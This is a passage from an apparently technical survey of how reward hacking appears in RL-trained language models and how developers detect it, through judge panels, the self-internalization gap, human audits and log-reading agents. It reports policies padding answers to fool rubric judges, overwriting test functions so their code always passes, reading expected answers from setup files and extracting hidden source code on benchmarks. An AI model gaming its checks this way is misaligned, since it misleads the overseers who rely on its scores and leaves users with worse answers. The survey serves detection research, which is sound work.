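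HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, supports the same conclusion. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. It lost about a fifth of its gain according to the published scores, although the paper's text says 25%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. None of these errors changes vocabulary or diversity in a characteristic way, so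 detecting them requires a second grader.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same class of judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't have the rubric.

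The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench prompts:

| | Study's own prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
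| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a list of three symptoms, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

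The 78.4% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of how often the trained answers were worse. The judges without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This fixed in advance how they would weigh the trade-off between length and accuracy that training had created. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors instead of their share, so an answer three times as long would lose points even if the same proportion of its claims were correct. On HealthBench, where the answers had grown less, the preference for the starting model was much weaker. It won 57% of the prompts with a clear verdict from both kinds of judge, compared with 82% on the study's own prompts.

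### Length and false claims in the four runs

Mahmoud and colleagues report enough data on all four runs to compare length growth with the judges' verdicts. The overall ratings apparently come from GPT-5.4 alone, so the medical figure differs slightly from the panel's.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in answer length | 4.1× | 2.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
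| Exploitation rate | 39% → 65% | 15–21% | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall rating without a rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Within each field, the policy whose answers grew more also lost more quality. This pattern does not hold across fields, because the weak-judge science run grew less than the strong-judge medical run but lost more quality. The researchers trained only four configurations, once each, so a second run of any of them might rank differently. The larger policies gave similar results, which lends some support to the weak-judge medical column but not to the other three.

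In the strong-judge medical run, answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. To see whether longer answers satisfied more items, the researchers followed 500 prompts through eight checkpoints and subtracted each prompt's average from every measurement, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the correlations. The share of presence items satisfied had a correlation of 0.53 with length, while the share of absence items satisfied had no correlation with length. Part of the 0.53 may only reflect that both quantities rose during training, because subtracting a prompt's average doesn't remove a trend common to all prompts. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well would have removed that trend.

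The researchers also counted claims for 200 of the prompts. Satisfying presence items correlated at 0.44 with the total number of claims and at 0.20 with the number of false claims, but its correlation with the share of claims that were false was almost exactly zero. The longer answers therefore seem to have contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims overall. Measuring only precision could have missed this increase in false claims.

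### The self-internalization gap

A panel of three frontier models costs three judge calls per answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric still in place.
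3. Compute it again for the same answer with only the original prompt.
4. Subtract the step 2 value from the step 3 value, and average over all the answers.

If an answer averages −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it, its gap is −0.4. The average gap is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric. As the average gap approaches zero, the policy's behaviour without the rubric becomes more like its behaviour with it.

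This comparison works because the model can write much better answers when it sees the rubric. The panel gave the starting model's medical answers 0.75 with the rubric in the instructions and 0.25 without it. RL with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38. In both weak-judge runs, answers written with the rubric stayed at about the same quality throughout training, so a shrinking gap in those runs means that answers written without the rubric got better, not that answers written with it got worse.

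Across the checkpoints of each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise early and then flatten will nearly always correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the three weak-judge medical runs, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with up to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The difference is small because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak. Longer answers don't explain the result. Within each field, answers lengthened more in the weak-judge run, but the gap stopped closing in that run.

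The gap can show that a policy has begun to exploit the judge's errors, but not that the rubric itself rewards the wrong things, because the gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric and the panel's reward also comes from the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model.

### Whether length was the cause

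*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the second problem in more detail. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training optimises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and each result is the average of three training runs.

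Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," one trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be buried in a wordy answer. In repeat runs, much of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. A developer who first compared outputs at step 100 would have missed the start of the decline.

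Length is the obvious suspect, and the researchers tested it by changing one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Mean length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Standard weighted sum of criteria | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same, with a strong KL penalty | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
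| Same criteria, grouped | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while answers remained very long.

Grouping rubric criteria can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, five about urgent care and five about background. One answer meets only the five urgent criteria. Another omits the emergency referral but meets the other four urgent criteria and three background ones. Summing the criteria gives the first answer 0.5 and the second 0.7, so the answer without the referral scores higher. If a group counts only when the answer meets every criterion in it, the first answer still scores 0.5 but the second scores 0.

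The researchers detected part of this incentive before any training by editing 300 of the starting model's answers and rescoring them. On a 100-point scale, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the standard reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. With grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. Grouping seems to have helped mostly by removing the reward for empty mentions, and less by protecting the most important advice.

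These results suggest that length is a good warning sign of reward hacking but a poor explanation for it. However, answers under the halved limit were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the test doesn't show that length is harmless at that level. Only one trained policy in the table came close to the starting model's appropriateness, and its answers were also close to the starting model's in length. But the KL penalty used to train it held back learning in general, including most of the gain in coverage, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

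Length was also a poor guide for choosing between trained policies. The policy with outputs of 6,800 characters was about as inappropriate as the one with 11,700, and both were worse than the grouped policy with 10,400. A developer who chose the shortest checkpoint with a decent coverage score could easily have chosen one of the worst.

The two studies disagree about the underlying problem. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that fail to penalise important faults, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum. Its results partly support both explanations. Adding one criterion to the standard checklist, requiring answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers acknowledge that this criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to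 be expected. No version that kept learning freely got appropriateness back to 54.1.

### Writing improved under the same kind of reward

The same researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's without seeing a rubric. They judged every pair in both orders and dropped ties and inconsistent verdicts. The starting model won these shares of the remaining comparisons:

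| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, the judges almost never preferred the starting model. The study doesn't report the length of the writing policy's answers before and after training, but it probably rose, because adding unrequested material raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, nearly as much as the 22.7 points in medicine. If so, a monitor that flagged only length would also have flagged the writing policy, which both judges considered much better than the starting model. Readers may want extra length more in a story than in a medical answer, though the researchers leave the reason open.

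### How far to trust the judges

The science row of the table shows most clearly why relying on a single judge is risky. On the same 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 and the starting model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy in 15 and the starting model in 151, and found no clear winner in the other 134.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdict also depended on the question. When asked whether each answer avoided repetition and included only useful material, it passed 35–42% of the starting model's science answers and at most 1% of the trained policy's. Yet it preferred the trained policy's answers overall, apparently because they were more complete. The two judges may have detected the same qualities and weighted them differently. If so, whether the trained policy's answers are worse depends on how much extra reading the developers will accept for completeness.

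The judge's model family also matters. Medical appropriateness fell by 8.2 points when scored by Doubao-lite, a relative of the model that supplied the training reward, and by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same criteria. The share of physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to 44–46% after. A policy that has learned to satisfy one model will probably also get generous scores from related models.

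Comparisons with experts suggest the judges are adequate at best. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on HealthBench scored 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 to the physicians' 0.57. Physicians agree with one another only moderately, so a small difference in appropriateness means little, but a fall of 28 points is hard to attribute to judge error.

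Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge thus matched the experts as well as the panel did, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been the panel's mistakes. The weak judge was only 4 to 6 points worse than the panel, but the policy trained on its verdicts lost roughly twice as much overall quality in medicine, and five times as much in science, as the policy trained on the strong judge's.

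Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also cite a benchmark of 18 judges whose accuracy on the harder half of disputed rubric items ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. A reference judge can also share the weakness that a policy has learned to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), policies trained with one judge also misled the stronger judge meant to check them.

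## Reading samples by hand

Judges and counters measure only what developers thought to check, so they can miss unexpected habits that a policy picks up. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no evaluation failed and no training metric spiked as the habit developed, but it eventually became hard to miss in the models' answers.

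An *audit* makes this kind of reading systematic. For one checkpoint, it has five steps:

1. Draw answers from the checkpoint and the starting model on the same prompts. Take some at random, then add the answers with the highest reward, the longest ones and those that have changed most.
2. Remove the model's name, the training step and the reward, and shuffle the answers.
3. Have two people read and label them independently.
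4. Report how often the two agree.
5. Turn each pattern they find into a counter, check the counter by hand and run it on every saved output.

### Which answers to read

Readers can estimate how common a pattern is only from the randomly sampled answers, so they should count those separately. The other answers help them find patterns that a random sample would probably miss. If a policy exploits its scorer, the exploits should be common among the highest-reward answers, and padding should be common among the longest.

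One can find the answers that have changed most by computing each answer's average log-probability per token under the starting model and reading those with the lowest values. The stray symbols that Motwani and colleagues found in generated stories would probably stand out this way. One can also read the old and new answers side by side for the prompts on which the reward has risen most.

For agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. It also recommends reading cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. When something looks odd, reading the five turns before and after it can be more useful than reading the whole transcript.

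A random sample can also miss a habit concentrated in a small part of a model's use. OpenAI traced the goblins to training for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A random sample of 50 responses has a 28% chance of containing none from that personality. Sampling each setting separately avoids this.

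### How many answers to read

If a share $p$ of outputs contains a hack, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of outputs contain a hack, the chance of at least one appearing in a random sample is 39% for 50 outputs and 95% for 300. If readers find no hack in $n$ samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hack rate $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $p = 3/n$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Finding nothing in 300 samples therefore puts the rate below about 1%, while finding nothing in 50 only puts it below about 6%.

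These figures assume that the samples are independent, so each should come from a different prompt. They also assume that readers recognise every hack. If readers notice only 60% of hacks, their chance of spotting a hack that occurs in 1% of outputs at least once in 300 samples falls from 95% to 84%.

Samples of this size are usually too small to show that a pattern has become more common. If readers find a pattern in 5 of 100 answers from the checkpoint and 1 of 100 from the starting model, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Counting the pattern automatically in all the outputs can settle the question.

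Before RL, a hack can be too rare to find by reading any practical number of samples. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, drew 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B before they trained it. They searched for 14 known kinds of response that can fool a judge without solving the problem, and found 19 such responses, or about one in 9,200. A random sample of 300 answers would have only a 3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 27,600 answers.

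RL can amplify such a pattern once a judge accepts it, especially on hard prompts. Under GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is 2.65. If six of the eight score 1, the advantage of each is only 0.58. On a hard prompt, an accepted hack is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard prompts. They first had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because the policy was otherwise unlikely to produce them often enough.

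Reward-ranked sampling becomes useful at this stage. Suppose that on hard prompts 17% of answers are correct and another 3% are hacks that the judge accepts. Hacks then make up 15% of the rewarded answers, so a sample of 20 rewarded answers has a 96% chance of containing at least one, compared with 46% for 20 random answers. In the untrained model, the few hacks would be hard to find among the many more correct answers with the same reward.

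Ranking by reward also stops helping when most answers get the maximum reward. Late in one of the runs described in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers got the maximum on 41% of prompts. Ranking can't separate good answers from hacks in those groups, so readers have to go back to random samples.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether an audit before training can predict which hack a policy will learn. They multiplied the rate at which the starting model produced each pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited pattern in only six. It therefore makes sense to run the judge on the odd answers that readers find in the starting model's output, even rare ones.

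### Labels and agreement

Readers need a definition before they can label samples consistently. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends starting with a general question, reading transcripts, narrowing the question to specific conditions, then validating the result on fresh transcripts with human review. Fresh transcripts matter because a definition written to fit a few examples will fit those examples well. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the researchers each read 100 transcripts to agree on a set of failures and their definitions.

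The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which both readers give the same label. This can be misleading for rare patterns. Suppose two readers each flag 5 of 100 answers but have only two of those in common. They agree on 94 answers, since neither flagged 92 of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reader flagged answers at random at the same rate as before. Here $p_e$ is 0.905, so $\kappa$ is only 0.37. The report should include both figures, calculated before the readers discuss their disagreements.

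Removing the model's name doesn't fully hide which model wrote an answer if one model's answers are three times as long. Readers can instead label pairs of similar length, or extracts of equal length, though extracts may leave out the passage that contains the hack.

### A test with planted biases

In most training runs, nobody knows when hacking began, so there is nothing to compare readers' judgments with. The biases planted by Wang, Hao and colleagues help with this. Their environment, CHERRL, scores each answer with two judges. One grades it against the rubric, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a polite or reassuring closing, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B in eight settings, one for each combination of a feature and a task, which was either following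 instructions or answering medical questions.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The researchers dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Some were gradual, and for the three-part format the estimated onset varied between steps 301 and 443 depending on the thresholds.

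Hacking tended to begin earlier when the feature appeared more often in good answers early in training. This makes early hacks harder to recognise because, for example, a friendly closing looks normal in a good medical answer.

The benchmark scores would not have made the problem obvious:

| | IFBench (instructions) | Arena-Hard | HealthBench (medicine) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
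| RL without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Three-part format | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
| Polite closing | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |

The first two columns of scores are for the policies trained on instructions, and the last two are for those trained on medicine. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, four of the six hacked policies scored within a point of the starting model. The self-praising instruction policy scored higher than the policy trained without a bias, although its IFBench score had fallen by a quarter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the hacked policies' habits. Two of the hacked medical policies also did slightly better than the starting model on HealthBench, so their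 losses are visible only in comparison with unbiased training.

Five of the researchers then labelled 120 answers from four of the hacked runs, with equal numbers from before, around and after the onset. They saw the prompt, the answer and a definition of the shortcut, but not the training step or the reward. Each marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. On average, two readers gave the same label 85% of the time and had a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, of 0.87. All five agreed on 85 of the 120 answers, and on 34 of the other 35 their labels differed by only one level.

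This is close to a best case for human readers. They had practised on examples and knew which shortcut to look for, whereas auditors of an ordinary run have to discover the shortcut themselves. The researchers also report only how well the labels agreed, not how they changed over training, so the audit doesn't confirm the onset dates.

Even a small sample would probably have contained examples of these hacks. The thresholds for the average bonus, 0.08 to 0.12, mean that between 16% and 24% of outputs already had the feature at onset. Even at 16%, a random sample of 20 outputs would have a 97% chance of including at least one example. The main difficulty for a reader is noticing that an ordinary-looking phrase has become more common, which requires comparison with earlier outputs.

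### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to make such comparisons. It receives the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the separate bonus. It reads outputs from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut, writes programs to count it, then narrows down when it began. They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, judging each step on its own. The table gives the step at which each placed the onset:

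| | Reference (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Medicine, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Medicine, polite closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
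| Medicine, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |

The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, was wrong by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where its answer was still within the range of plausible dates. The simple monitor missed all three medical runs, and giving it the scores as well didn't help. This fits the idea that such habits look harmless when a reader sees one step at a time.

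The agent worked on the complete log after training, so these errors are not delays in raising an alarm. An agent monitoring a live run would have no later outputs to compare against and might need many more steps to become confident.

The agent was also better at identifying when a hack began than at explaining it. On another model, it placed the onset of medical self-praise at step 459, one step from the reference, but named a formatting template as the cause. A person should therefore read the agent's evidence before anyone changes the reward to fix the cause it names.

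The method uses about 1.7 million tokens per run and costs about 5 cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because all six test runs contained hacking. The two settings in which the policy had not learned the shortcut would have been a natural way to measure it. The false-alarm rate matters when hacking is uncommon. If one run in ten is hacked and a detector catches every case but also flags 30% of clean runs, only 27% of its alarms are real.

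Wang and colleagues draw advice for human auditors from the agent's successes and failures. In one early trial with a different model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed the start of a shortcut at step 631 instead of 116. An auditor should count a suspected shortcut at widely spaced checkpoints, find where it begins to rise, then read closely around that point. Convincing evidence would show that the shortcut was rare beforehand, rose sharply and continued to earn reward afterwards.

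### Turning a pattern into a counter

After readers find a pattern in a few hundred answers, a good counter can measure it in all of them. Lyu and colleagues tested their counters on 150 responses that two people had labelled without seeing the counters' results, and the counters matched every label. By the rule of three, this puts the error rate below about 2% on similar responses. The counters also flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions.

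A counter can also miss reworded versions of a pattern, so it makes sense to read some of the outputs it doesn't flag. Suppose a counter flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and readers find hacks in 45 of 50 flagged outputs and 1 of 50 unflagged ones. That gives an estimated 450 hacks among the flagged outputs and 190 among the rest. The total is 640, or 6.4% of outputs, compared with the 5% that the counter flagged. The estimate of 190 is very rough because it rests on a single example.

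Once a counter has flagged answers that contain a pattern, a judge can regrade them with an instruction not to reward it. The change in score shows how much of the reward depended on the pattern. In *OPD Before RL*, this kind of regrading lowered the self-praising run's score from 0.830 to 0.404.

The judge had to quote a supporting passage for each point of content it credited. A program then removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Most of the correction came from the new instruction, which told the same judge model what to ignore. The instruction lowered the score to 0.422, and the program's checks lowered it by only another 0.018.

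In another run, the policy learned to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and to discuss performance, and the judge gave it all 30 points. A search for self-praise could easily miss such responses. The researchers wrote a second counter for responses with at least five bullet points that begin with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". It flagged 42.6% of responses late in training, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

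This rule also flags legitimate step-by-step advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so the 42.6% is not the rate of hacking. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers with the same instruction could reveal hacks that the counter missed, and would show whether the instruction also makes the judge harsher on honest answers.

### Hacks that leave the text looking normal

Some hacks have little to do with how the text reads. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to solve programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, and a flaw in the setup let the model's code replace that function. The model could then write a test that always passed and earn the reward whether or not its solution worked.

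Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps, it was exploiting the flaw in every run. On new problems, 79% of the trained models' answers passed only their own tests. Another 14% were correct but replaced the test function anyway.

The four kinds of text proxy are not designed to detect replaced tests. A replacement test can be two lines long, so it may barely change the answer's length, and it uses ordinary programming vocabulary. The solutions above it can still differ from one another, which keeps semantic diversity up. A program also contains few factual claims to check. The researchers found the hacks by running the original tests separately, where the model's code couldn't replace them. A script can also count the answers that define a function with the name given in the prompt. Searching for one fixed name is less reliable, because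 the trained models still replaced the function when the researchers gave it other names.

This experiment also shows that an audit of the starting model can miss a hack the model later learns. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that would initially have earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step of 256 answers. To earn that many, a pattern must appear in at least 0.75% of answers, and a random sample of about 400 would have a 95% chance of including it. The programming model initially used its hack in 0.09% of answers, enough for at most 0.23 rewards per 256 answers, but still learned it. The two experiments used different models, tasks and learning rates, so a threshold from one doesn't apply to the other.

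Agents that use a computer have even more ways to pass a test without doing the task. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes an audit of 712 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, of which 500 had passed. A judge model read each passing run alongside the task, a reference solution and the automatic checker's output. The judge flagged 24 runs as reward hacking, including eight in which the agent had read the expected answer from the task's setup files. Counting all 24 as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. The flagged runs came from only 10 of the 89 tasks, so an auditor who read many runs of a few tasks could easily have found none.

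How evaluators treat such runs can change a result far more than this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

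| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it isn't a neutral choice. Reports should therefore state how the auditors defined cheating and give the result for each way of handling the runs.

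### How audits compare with proxies

| | Text statistics | Human readers | Log-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very little per output | Minutes per answer for each reader | About 5 cents per run in Wang and colleagues' tests |
| Coverage | Every output at every checkpoint | Usually a few hundred outputs | Reads a selection, but can run counts on the whole log |
| Unknown hacks | Only those that change the statistic | Any that a reader recognises | Found all six planted hacks, with no test on clean runs |
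| Repeatability | Exact for the same outputs and settings | Varies with readers and definitions | Onset dates varied by about 8 steps between repeats |

If two people each read the same 300 answers at three minutes per answer, they spend 30 hours in total, which is too long to repeat at every checkpoint. Most developers would do better to run the statistics continuously, read a small sample on a fixed schedule, and do a full audit before a release or when a statistic changes sharply. The scheduled reading is needed because some hacks, such as replacing tests, may never change a statistic.

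Human readers are least reliable on content that requires expertise. Someone without medical training can see that an answer is long and repetitive, but not that it recommends the wrong dose. Experts also disagree with each other, so a study that uses them still needs to report how much they agree. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* observes that a thorough review of one transcript can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. If the assisting model is related to the judge that supplied the reward, it may overlook the same faults.

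Another problem is that readers skim long outputs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. This works well for finding stock openings and closings but can miss a false claim or a loop in the middle, so some outputs need a full reading. Length also affects model judges. In the programming experiment, a model judge used as a monitor was less accurate on longer answers, and during one run the answers grew much longer and more hacks got past it.

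Persuasive errors are the hardest errors to catch by hand. Wen and colleagues found that RL can train a policy to write wrong answers that people accept. Two readers convinced by the same false argument will agree with each other, so a high kappa doesn't show that their labels are correct. It helps to give readers more time and a reference solution, and to have them check a few claims against a source before judging the whole answer. A reference panel of judges can give a second opinion, but a persuasive answer may mislead the panel too. For code and mathematics, it is safer to run the program or check the result independently before reading the model's explanation.
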